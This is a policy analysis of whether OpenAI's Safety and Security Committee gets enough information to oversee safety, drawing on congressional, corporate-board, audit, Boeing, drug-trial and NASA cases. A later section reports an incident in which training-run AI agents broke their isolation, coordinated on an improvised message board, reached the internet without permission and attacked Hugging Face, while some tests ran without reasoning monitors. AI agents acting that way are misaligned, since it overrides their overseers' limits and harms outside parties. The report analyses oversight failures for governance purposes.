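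A handful of people with access to raw records therefore overturned an account that the CIA's overseers had been hearing for years, but too late to prevent anything. The interrogation programme began in 2002, and the CIA didn't brief the full committee until September 2006, hours before President Bush announced it to the public. President Obama had ended it by the time Jones's team began its study. Rockefeller, by contrast, heard about the surveillance programme while it was running but had nobody to help him judge it.

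Committee staff don't always learn about secret work before others do. The Senate Intelligence Committee had a professional staff in 2002, but the CIA kept its interrogation programme from nearly all of them by briefing only the committee's leaders.

### Why nobody raised an alarm sooner

Journalists used leaks to expose both programmes, after the surveillance had been going on for four years and the interrogations for about three. The political scientist Amy Zegart offered a general explanation for such delays in *Eyes on Spies* (2011), a study of how Congress oversees intelligence agencies. Relying on outsiders to raise the alarm works fairly well for farm policy, because farmers know when a programme hurts them and belong to groups that complain. Most people affected by a secret programme don't know about it, and few organised groups speak for them.

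Zegart added that members of Congress gain little by making up for this with their own inspections, because voters rarely reward work on intelligence and much of it has to stay secret. The House also limits how long most members can serve on its intelligence committee, as the Senate did until 2004, so members tend to leave about when they have learned the subject. These limits make experienced staff more valuable, because staff can stay.

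Her argument fits an unreleased model well, since hardly anyone but employees could raise an alarm about one. Some intelligence agency employees raised concerns about both programmes internally, yet the public still had to wait years to learn about them.

### How far the comparison carries

A safety committee has a narrower job than Congress. House and Senate committees had about 2,370 staff in 2022 to cover the entire federal government. The intelligence committees are a closer match, with 42 staff in the Senate and 32 in the House that year, but even they oversee many agencies. The SSC oversees one company, so its staff would need to learn little beyond that company's tests, systems and people, and could learn those in detail.

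The SSC also has only five members and no separate majority and minority staffs. Its staff could brief all five in one meeting, and no rule like the one that silenced Rockefeller needs to keep members and staff from talking to each other. But a committee of five has fewer members who might ask an awkward question against the chair's wishes than a congressional committee of twenty does.

Directors don't face elections, so they lack the worst incentives in Congress, such as the need to embarrass a rival party before November or protect a president from their own side. But elections also drive much of congressional oversight. Control of a chamber changes hands every few years, and the new majority then has a strong reason to investigate what the old one ignored. The SSC has no opposition waiting to take over. Three of its members also sit on the company's board, so its position is more like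 unified government, under which congressional committees do less oversight with the same number of staff.

The pace is also different, since Jones's team took nearly four years and a developer can train and release several models in that time. AI could now do much of the reading and searching far faster, but the committee would have to decide whether to trust the company's own models to search the company's records.

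OpenAI's safety committee should be able to get records more easily than Congress can, because the Foundation controls the company and can replace its directors, while a president can claim executive privilege and fight Congress in court for years. But the Senate committee also had good formal access to CIA records, and the agency could still take documents back because the committee's staff read them on computers the CIA ran. OpenAI could do the same with training logs if the safety committee's staff read them only on the company's systems and could not keep copies.

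## Do boards that rely on management catch safety problems?

Like the members of OpenAI's SSC, directors of ordinary companies work part-time and depend on management for information. Board meetings are private, so researchers usually have to guess what directors do from public events, such as a chief executive's departure. In Israel, however, two researchers were able to read the minutes of board meetings.

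### What directors do in meetings

*What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) examines minutes from eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The minutes cover a year at each company between 2007 and 2009 and record what everyone said. According to their 2011 working paper, they covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, at which directors made a decision or received an update 2,459 times.

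The boards voted at least partly against the chief executive 2.5% of the time, and only 1% of the time on business matters. Management gave them more than one option about 1% of the time. Otherwise they could only accept or reject a single proposal, like the legislature in Niskanen's model. They asked for more information on 8% of issues.

A low rate of dissent doesn't prove that directors approved proposals without scrutiny. Chief executives may have dropped proposals they expected to lose, and directors often argued before a vote and then voted together. In 63% of meetings, the board asked for information, took an initiative of its own, or declined to follow the chief executive.

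The boards also differed in how often they asked for more information, from 1% of issues to 21%. At two large companies, each chief executive wanted the board to approve an expensive early-retirement plan. One board approved it almost immediately, based on a total cost whose assumptions nobody had explained. The other had a detailed breakdown but still wanted to know which employees would qualify, and waited until the next meeting to approve the plan.

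Larger boards asked for more updates, and each extra director present made disagreement with the chief executive about 20% more likely. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that directors will leave the checking to one another, so this finding is mildly encouraging.

In the case most like a safety problem, a chief executive was good at launching projects but bad at running the company. The operating figures got so bad that he stopped reporting them to the board. The directors took many months to push him out. They had at least been getting regular figures, so they had a chance to notice when the reports stopped.

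Eleven companies in one small country, most of them wholly state-owned, are weak evidence about boards elsewhere. Their directors earned only $185 to $350 a meeting, and better-paid directors might work harder. The minutes also omit private conversations, and readers can't tell from them how many problems the boards never heard about.

### What happens when directors are short of time

Masulis and Zhang (2018), in *How Valuable are Independent Directors?*, looked for directors of US companies in the S&P 1500 index who were distracted by events such as a serious illness, a major award, or a crisis at another company where they had an important role. In a typical year between 2000 and 2013, about a fifth of independent directors were distracted in this way.

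Distracted directors missed more meetings and were more likely to leave the board. Their companies became less profitable and made worse acquisitions. Accounting quality suffered mainly when the distracted directors sat on the audit committee, which oversees the accounts. Masulis and Zhang's explanation is that a distracted director finds it harder to gather information and so relies more on what management provides.

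In *Distracted Directors*, Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel (2014) separated the effect of being busy from the effect of being a bad director. When a director dies, colleagues on the same committee have to take over the work, which leaves them less time for other boards they sit on. The economists studied 633 such deaths between 1988 and 2007. After a sudden death, shares in the colleagues' other companies fell by 1.55% on average. They didn't move significantly if the colleague had served on the same board as the dead director but on different committees.

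The fall was larger when the shared committee was the audit committee. The quality of these companies' reported earnings declined afterwards, which suggests that investors had not just overreacted.

Deaths are close to random, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than most of the research on congressional staff. The evidence concerns money rather than safety, and neither study tested whether staff could have made up for the lost time. But if taking on one colleague's share of committee work can weaken a director's oversight of another company, five part-time people with a remit as wide as the SSC's probably miss things too.

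### How audit committees manage without a large staff

Audit committees are the best example of an oversight committee that doesn't need its own staff. They consist of part-time directors and usually have few or no employees, yet they oversee the accounts of companies that may employ a hundred thousand people.

Modern audit committees date from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after large accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Enron had an audit committee and an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. But in 2000 Andersen earned about $27 million from Enron for consulting and other work, on top of $25 million for the audit, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron's managers.

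Section 301 of the Act, now part of the U.S. Code, keeps a company off US stock exchanges unless its audit committee meets several conditions:

- The committee appoints the outside auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work, and the auditor reports directly to the committee.
- Members are independent directors who take no other fees from the company.
- The committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers.
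- The company pays for the auditor and the advisers, and the committee decides how much funding is appropriate.
- The committee has a procedure for handling complaints about accounting, and employees can use it confidentially and anonymously.

Other parts of the same law affect what the committee hears. The auditor must describe the alternative accounting treatments it discussed with management, their effects, and which one it prefers, so directors see alternatives, which the Israeli boards almost never did. An auditor can no longer sell bookkeeping or internal audit services to a company it audits, and the partner in charge must hand the audit to another partner after five years.

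The New York Stock Exchange also requires an internal audit function, a team that checks a company's risk management and internal controls. NYSE's *Text of the Proposed Rule Changes* lets a company outsource this work, but not to its outside auditor. The audit committee must meet the internal auditors separately from management, discuss their budget and staffing, and ask the outside auditor whether anyone restricted its access to information. Other US exchanges had no similar requirement in 2013, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

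An audit committee can manage with few employees of its own because other people examine the company's records and report to it. The committee hires the outside auditor, sets its fee and can replace it. Auditors follow detailed accounting standards, and a federal oversight board inspects audit firms. The committee can usually ask whether the company followed the rules without having to work out what the rules should be.

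A safety committee has much less outside checking to rely on than an audit committee. Developers commission outside groups such as METR to test particular models. But in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that outside checks extended to a developer's governance or its compliance with its own safety framework. There is also no agreed standard for how hard an evaluator should try to draw out a dangerous capability. To copy the audit committee, the SSC would have to choose evaluators itself, have them report to it, and have someone who could judge their work.

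### Did the reforms improve detection?

It is hard to say whether boards that rely on management catch safety problems. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In surveys, people who knew the subject thought the Act had improved financial reporting. Its costs were substantial and fell hardest on small companies, though they declined over time. *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (The D&O Diary, 2014) summarises the review as finding it difficult to show that the Act was beneficial overall.

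Part of the trouble is that researchers have no good comparison group, as with staffing in Congress. The Act applied to many companies at about the same time, just after scandals had made everyone more careful.

Auditors' reports seem to contain useful warnings. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, describes a study of about 14,000 opinions by auditors on companies' internal controls. Where auditors reported serious weaknesses, frauds were more likely to be discovered within the next three years. But these opinions come from a different part of the Act, so the study doesn't test what audit committees contribute.

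*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses Arthur Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud goes unnoticed. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, and more fraud emerged at those companies than at others. If they had been no more dishonest than other companies, the difference implies that only about a third of corporate fraud comes to light in normal times. The data come from the years around the reforms, so they can't show whether that share has since risen, but they suggest that ordinary oversight missed a lot of fraud that closer scrutiny could find.

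Tips uncover more cases than audits do, at least for fraud by a company's own staff. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that tips uncovered almost three times as many of them as internal audits, the next most common method.

This supports requiring a complaints channel, but the sample contains only frauds that somebody detected. Colleagues also tend to notice something odd when someone embezzles, whereas there may be no one who noticed signs of an AI capability that every test missed.

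### Boeing before and after its safety committee

While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, its audit committee concentrated on financial risks. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to the board, and not to ignore the warnings that system produces. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing on both points, and in September 2021, in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that both claims could proceed.

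According to the ruling, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes. The board didn't discuss the subject regularly, and it had no procedure requiring management to report on it and no channel of its own for employees' safety concerns. Management's occasional reports contained mostly good news. After the first crash, the directors' first briefing was an optional telephone call more than three weeks later.

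The court was only deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, so it had to read the facts in the shareholders' favour. The directors' insurers then paid $237.5 million to settle, so no trial tested the claims. But much of the shareholders' account came from Boeing's own board papers, which makes it hard to discount.

Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. The company also set up a new safety organisation, whose head reported to both the committee and the chief engineer. On paper, these changes fixed much of what the court later criticised.

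On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an almost new 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 to reach damaged rivets, and Boeing had no record of the work.

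The investigators concluded in 2025 that Boeing's failures to follow its own process for removing parts were repetitive and systemic. No director could have been expected to spot four missing bolts, but somebody who compared a sample of factory jobs with the paperwork would have had a good chance of finding the pattern. In February 2024, an expert panel appointed by the Federal Aviation Administration also reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its other employees on safety.

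This one accident weakens the case for relying on a committee alone, but it doesn't prove that the committee was useless, since nobody can count the accidents it may have prevented. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose a law that would require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Such a law would close the gap Boeing had in 2018, when nobody on its board was responsible for safety, but Boeing had already closed that gap by 2024.

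### Why drug-trial committees can catch problems

Many large clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, which can recommend stopping the trial if the treatment is doing harm. Its members are mostly doctors and statisticians who meet a few times a year, so they have no more time than company directors do. The sponsor, often a drug company, usually appoints and pays them, and they can only give advice, so the committee has less formal power than the SSC.

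Committees that monitor blinded drug trials get results that the sponsor's staff normally don't see. Patients and their doctors don't know who is getting the drug, and the sponsor's staff normally don't either. A separate statistician who does know compares the groups while the trial is running and sends the results to the committee. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (2006) recommends keeping this work apart from the people who run the trial.

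In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a heart drug, in about 15,000 people. On 30 November its chief executive told investors that the drug could be one of the most important of its generation. Two days later Pfizer ended the trial on the monitoring committee's advice. In the group taking torcetrapib 82 patients had died, compared with 51 in a group of about the same size that was not taking it.

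If the drug had made no difference, a gap that wide would have arisen by chance in about one trial in a hundred. But anyone who saw only the combined figure, 133 deaths among 15,000 patients at high risk of heart disease, would have had no obvious reason for alarm. The committee could act because its statistician had the figures for each group.

A committee with its own analysis can also correct the company. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its covid vaccine had been 79% effective in a trial conducted mostly in the United States. The trial's monitoring committee had seen newer data and objected that the company might be using outdated information. AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76% the same week. The difference was small, but the committee could catch it only because it didn't depend on the company's summary.

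AI developers would find parts of this hard to copy. A trial committee has to answer a narrow question, whether one group is doing worse than the other, and it often agrees in advance how large a difference would justify stopping the trial. An AI developer's safety committee has to consider harms that nobody has yet thought to measure. The trial committee also knows more than the company about how the drug is doing, whereas managers at an AI developer see test results long before any director does. An outside evaluator could at least send some results to the committee and management at the same time.

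### Why NASA's safety staff didn't

NASA had many safety staff when the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't pursue their requests.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the shuttle's safety organisations got most of their money from the shuttle programme, the part of NASA they were supposed to check, and couldn't carry out detailed analyses of their own. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike, but they were passive and didn't pass on the engineers' doubts. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

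The investigators also criticised how information reached managers. One slide had a note near the bottom that the foam was far outside the range of the tests behind the damage estimate. The foam was about 640 times the volume of the test pieces. The investigators thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at risk.

After the Challenger disaster in 1986, NASA created a new safety office at its headquarters. The 2003 investigators found that this office still had no direct authority over the shuttle's safety work. They recommended a separate technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for costs or schedules.

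| Overseer | Who examines the detailed evidence | Who controls their appointment or budget | How the overseer recognises a problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit committee | Outside and internal auditors | The committee, for the outside auditor | Accounting standards |
| Trial monitoring committee | A separate statistician | Usually the sponsor, before any results exist | One group does worse than the other |
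| NASA's shuttle safety staff | Mostly the programme's own engineers | The shuttle programme | Case-by-case judgement |
| SSC, on public evidence | Company employees | Company management | A safety framework that leaves much to judgement |

The difference is that NASA's safety staff couldn't do their own analysis, and the programme's managers controlled their budget. The number of staff doesn't explain it, because a trial committee may rely on a single statistician and NASA had a whole organisation. Who pays for the work doesn't matter much either, since companies pay their auditors and drug companies pay for the trial statistics.

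These are well-known cases rather than a fair sample, and accounts and drug trials are easier to check than frontier models. Still, they suggest that the SSC would be making a mistake if it hired twenty people who depended on the company for their information and careers. Two or three people who could run their own checks would probably be more useful.

### Internal audit at an AI developer

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies should adopt the internal audit function standard in other industries. The auditors would work inside the company but report directly to the board. Executives would still tell directors how large the risks were, and the head of internal audit would tell them how far to trust that assessment, for instance by pointing out flaws in the company's testing method.

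Schuett gives several reasons why a developer's tests might mislead its board, with something auditors could do about each:

- The developer may never test for a particular capability. Auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and find out what other developers run.
- Results from the laboratory may not carry over to the real world. Auditors could try to predict later results from earlier ones, to see how much the tests reveal.
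- The people who build a model often test it too, and they want to release it. Auditors could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge optimistic readings.
- A model might behave well only because it is being deceptive. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for that directly.

Auditors could also check whether the company follows its safety framework. A pause is very expensive, so employees have a strong incentive to conclude that safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether compliance is real or superficial. Employees could take concerns to the auditors, who could pass them on to the board.

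As of 2024, Schuett knew of no frontier developer with an internal audit function. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has since pushed developers toward having one. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies that sign the code must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

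Schuett concedes that internal audit causes friction and may delay releases. Executives might also become more guarded, as the theory of friendly boards predicts. A more serious worry is that management can capture the auditors, much as the shuttle programme had too much influence over NASA's safety staff. Caputo's proposed protections for OpenAI's internal safety teams would help against capture. The board would have to confirm the teams' members, managers couldn't easily remove them, and the teams' money would come from a fund that didn't depend on the company's growth.

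Finding people who understand both auditing and frontier AI would be difficult too, because there are few of them. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. They also warn against auditing only committees and procedures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it had left a known software flaw unpatched.

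The usual audit timetable wouldn't suit AI either. Companies typically audit their riskiest areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so an annual audit would miss two or three releases. Auditors can do a narrower review in six to eight weeks, quick enough to inform a release decision if they start early.

If OpenAI listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange, the exchange's rules would require it to set up internal audit within a year. The rules wouldn't require the auditors to look at dangerous capabilities, and the auditors would normally report to the company's own board, not to the SSC. Under the California memorandum, Zico Kolter should still see any reports that reached the company's directors, but he couldn't decide what the auditors investigated unless OpenAI gave the SSC a say in their plans.

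## What does OpenAI's record show about what reaches its overseers?

OpenAI's history is the most direct evidence of what a frontier developer's board hears about safety. Much of that history became public in 2026. In May, former directors and executives testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and in August, OpenAI published a long account of the Hugging Face incident.

### The board that heard about ChatGPT on Twitter

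Before OpenAI had a safety committee, the nonprofit's whole board oversaw safety. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, served on the board from 2021 until late 2023. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her claim that Altman withheld information from the directors for years and sometimes lied to them. She said the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" when the company launched it in November 2022. She repeated this in court, according to *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (Daily Journal, 2026).

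Toner also said that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which left them unable to tell how well those processes worked.

One of those processes was review by the Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that examined new models before release. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip this review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she said no. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that Microsoft had made GPT-4 available in India through its search engine Bing before the group had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial* (2026). Campbell didn't think the model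 was very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

Murati was able to check what Altman had told her by asking Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. To make the same check, a director would have needed to know that the review existed, that someone had claimed an exception to it, and whom to ask about the claim.

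Altman disputes these accounts. According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk's lawyer listed four former colleagues and directors who had testified that Altman misled them, and Altman said he disagreed. He also told the court that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" in 2023, but that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board after the dispute, rejected Toner's claims in 2024. They pointed out that ChatGPT began as a research project and ran on a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

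The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told the directors. Several witnesses had reasons to think badly of Altman. Toner had helped dismiss him, and Murati now runs another AI company. Still, Taylor and Summers answered the ChatGPT complaint by saying the launch was minor, and did not say that the board had known about it. Toner is probably right about what happened, and Taylor and Summers have a fair reason for not calling it a safety failure.

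Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. In November 2023 the directors used their strongest power and dismissed Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse, and he returned within days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

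These directors had no good way to check each of Altman's statements. Over years, their doubts grew into a judgement about his honesty, which they could act on only by removing him. If somebody working for the board had been able to call the legal department, the directors could instead have challenged Altman over one model's review, and they would have been much more likely to win that argument.

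### Two delays and many questions

Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that there had been no pushback when it used its authority. Lopatto and Field (2026) covered his testimony for The Verge, and Not For Private Gain quotes more of it from the transcript.

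The SSC has asked for more data and apparently held models back until it had an answer. This is the best public evidence that it does more than rubber-stamp management's decisions, because it must have noticed that something was missing from what management presented. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests much the same tactic for a superior who knows less than her subordinate.

Nobody has published how many models the committee reviewed, so it is hard to say whether two formal delays are many or few. Kolter testified about 600 days after the committee became independent in September 2024. If major releases came 110 days apart, as Gomez and colleagues estimate, the committee would have reviewed five or six major models in that time and delayed about a third of them. If it also reviewed smaller models, thirty in total, it delayed about 7%. Both rates are above the 2.5% at which the Israeli boards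 voted against their chief executives.

But Kolter gave few details in court, so the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed in the meantime. A three-day delay to get a missing table of results would be much weaker evidence of oversight than a two-month delay to add a new safeguard. The lack of pushback may mean that executives respect the committee, or that the committee has never asked them to give up much.

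Kolter's examples also concern models that management had already brought to the committee for review. During a review, the company wants something from the committee, so it has a reason to answer the committee's questions. His testimony is therefore little evidence of what the committee hears between reviews.

Kolter told the court that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI and listed their teams, so he evidently knows how the company organises this work. But as far as anyone outside the company knows, all of these people report to management.

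### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident

On the day Kolter testified, an AI agent (a copy of a model working on its own task) in one of OpenAI's training runs left a note in a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI meant these agents to be isolated from one another, but other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the dates.

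| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The news did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
| 27 June | Security responders traced an alert to a test of hacking ability, in which agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
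| 5 July | Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the service | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Staff had learned of Hugging Face's announcement, the day before, that it had suffered a security incident | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | An alert led responders to their own agents, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face, and went public on 21 July |

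By the end of June, at least two groups of employees had seen the message board. But OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible for handling the July outage didn't know the board existed or why it mattered. They repaired the service, which happened to wipe the board, and let the tests resume. Agents had set up a new board by the following day. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

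The economic models of briefings assume that the overseen party knows the facts and chooses which to pass on. In early July, the managers who would have briefed the SSC didn't have the facts. If they had told Kolter everything they knew on 7 July, he would have heard only about a compromised service and a successful repair, so more candor from them would not have helped. The committee would have needed a source below those managers, or somebody of its own who compared alerts from several teams.

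Such a person might have caught it. Both earlier sightings came before the decision to resume testing, and an investigator would obviously ask after a break-in what else had been happening on the same system. But the late-May team would have had to write down what it saw, and the reader would have had to recognise its importance even though OpenAI's own responders had judged that the test could continue. The warnings are much easier to recognise in hindsight.

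The gap in monitoring would have been easier to find. OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag suspicious behaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Even without understanding how the agents behaved, a committee member could have asked in the spring for a list of tests that ran without monitors. Somebody would then have had to check that the list was complete.

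Employees seem to have known something was wrong. Not For Private Gain quotes one admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

Not For Private Gain also stresses that OpenAI realised what its models had done only after Hugging Face had gone public. That order is right, but OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July. Nobody connected it with Hugging Face at first, but responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face about them. So OpenAI would probably have discovered the attack without the announcement, though no earlier than six days after the main intrusion ended.

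The public record doesn't show when the SSC first heard of this. During the response, the teams involved reported regularly to executive leadership. On 24 July a spokesperson said the company was conducting a review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). In September Not For Private Gain still could not establish whether the committee had played any role beforehand, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier isolation failures.

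It is also unclear what the committee did to oversee the review. Near the end of its technical report, OpenAI states that its established safety governance processes covered the investigation and the repairs. It then describes the general duties of the Safety Advisory Group and the SSC. The passage mentions nothing the SSC asked for, found or changed.

The outside investigators couldn't fill this gap. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions. Their report, by Wijk and colleagues, concentrated on the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. That left OpenAI and the SSC to find out who had received the early warnings and why the warnings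 went no further.

OpenAI has admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It plans to define what triggers an escalation, how staff should escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause an activity or approve restarting it. These changes are sensible, but as OpenAI describes them, they don't include a rule for when someone must tell the SSC.

### Decisions with no named decision-maker

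OpenAI made several large safety decisions in the following months, and it is hard to tell what part the SSC played in any of them.

In May, Kolter told a court that OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for work on the company's safety framework. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the team, which the company denies. The disputed change came at the end of July. According to Constantin, the newspaper reported that OpenAI called the change streamlining before a stock market listing, and that nobody appeared to have lost their job. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its reply.

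This change affected who assembles the evidence that the SSC relies on, so the committee had good reason to want a say, even though management normally decides how to organise its own teams. Whether the committee's contract with the company gives it a say depends on what counts as an action "relating to safety and security", which OpenAI hasn't explained.

In August, OpenAI also announced in the company's name that it would slow work on Astra. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later cleared the model for release as GPT-6 Astra. Under the company's framework, Altman or somebody he designated would have made that decision on the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The SSC would also have had to approve it if its approval right covers releases.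 It isn't clear who made the decision or whether the SSC approved it.

A related problem was visible to outsiders. OpenAI's framework has no specific safeguards for a model with Critical capabilities, because the company intended to add them before it had such a model. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI rated Astra Critical before adding them. On 18 August the company was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and ten days later it restarted its largest training run.

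The framework also promises a review at least once a year, and the published version was 17 months old by September. A director could have noticed both problems without staff by reading a public document. The committee may have pressed for an update in private without success, or it may not have had the time. Staff could still have helped by drafting the missing rules or pressing the people who were supposed to write them.

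In late September OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Management probably made the decision, since an executive explained it in terms of company standards, but OpenAI would have given much the same explanation if the SSC had refused its approval.

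Abandoning a planned release is expensive, so this is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI will stop a model for safety reasons. If management made the decision, it would not count as a committee veto, even though the system worked.

### Why a low number of vetoes proves little

A committee may veto very little because management fixes problems before presenting a model, or because the committee doesn't see the problems that remain. These explanations require opposite responses. They are also connected, because managers have more reason to fix a problem if they expect the committee to find it.

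Suppose that ten releases in every hundred start out with a serious problem. Let s be the share of problems that the committee would find on its own, and suppose that management, knowing this, fixes the same share in advance. If the two shares are independent, then in every hundred releases there will be

10 × s × (1 − s) vetoes and 10 × (1 − s)² bad releases.

| Share of problems the committee would find | Vetoes per 100 releases | Bad releases per 100 |
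| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A committee that misses nearly every problem vetoes as often as one that catches nearly every problem, but it lets through 81 times as many bad releases. If managers could predict exactly which problems the committee would find, they would fix only those, and the committee would never veto anything.

If a committee that hires staff starts out finding few problems, its vetoes should rise as the staff learn the work, then fall as managers adapt. The staff might therefore seem obstructive to someone who looked only at the first two years, or useless to someone who looked only at the fifth.

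The example assumes that managers know about the problems they are supposed to fix. In the Hugging Face incident they didn't, so the prospect of a tough committee couldn't have made them act. Problems that nobody in management has recognised lead to more bad releases but no more vetoes, unless the committee can find them itself.

Kolter's two formal delays and his requests for data make it unlikely that the SSC sees nothing, but we can't tell from them which half of the table the SSC belongs in.

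### Records that would tell the difference

The committee and the company presumably already have most of the records that would help. The table lists what an outsider with access to those records could look for.

| Record | A sign of real oversight | A sign of rubber-stamping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information requests | Specific questions, some about matters the briefing left out | General questions about what management presented |
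| Tests commissioned | The committee chose some tests or evaluators itself | Every result came from management's own plan |
| Conditions on approvals | Somebody later checked whether management had met them | No conditions, or nobody checked |
| Drafts of release plans | Managers strengthened a plan because they expected the committee to object | The committee approved the first draft unchanged |
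| Dissents | Members sometimes recorded doubts or voted against | No trace of disagreement, even in discussion |
| Dates of incidents | The committee heard soon after the first employees did | The committee heard when the public did |

Drafts are the most direct evidence that management fixes problems before the committee raises them. If an early plan for a model had two safeguards and the final one had four, and an employee wrote in an internal message that the committee would have asked for more, then the committee influenced the plan without vetoing anything. The Israeli researchers who read board minutes couldn't see this kind of influence, because it happens before the meeting.

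Dissents are weaker evidence, because directors may argue first and then vote the same way, as they often did on the Israeli boards. Minutes that record the discussion would be more useful than a list of votes.

The dates of incidents are probably the most useful of all, since they show whether the committee learns of problems in time, which is what it needs most. For each serious incident, somebody would write down when the first employee noticed it, when management understood it, and when the committee heard about it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI has published the first two dates (late May and 20 July) but not the third.

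Publishing counts every year could backfire. A committee that had to report how many questions it asked could easily ask more just to raise the count, and members who knew that outsiders would read their dissents might write them for that audience. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could avoid some of these problems by reading a sample of the records in private. OpenAI has already agreed that leaders of the nonprofit and the company will meet regularly with the attorneys general's offices, though nothing about those meetings is public.

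### The annual mission report

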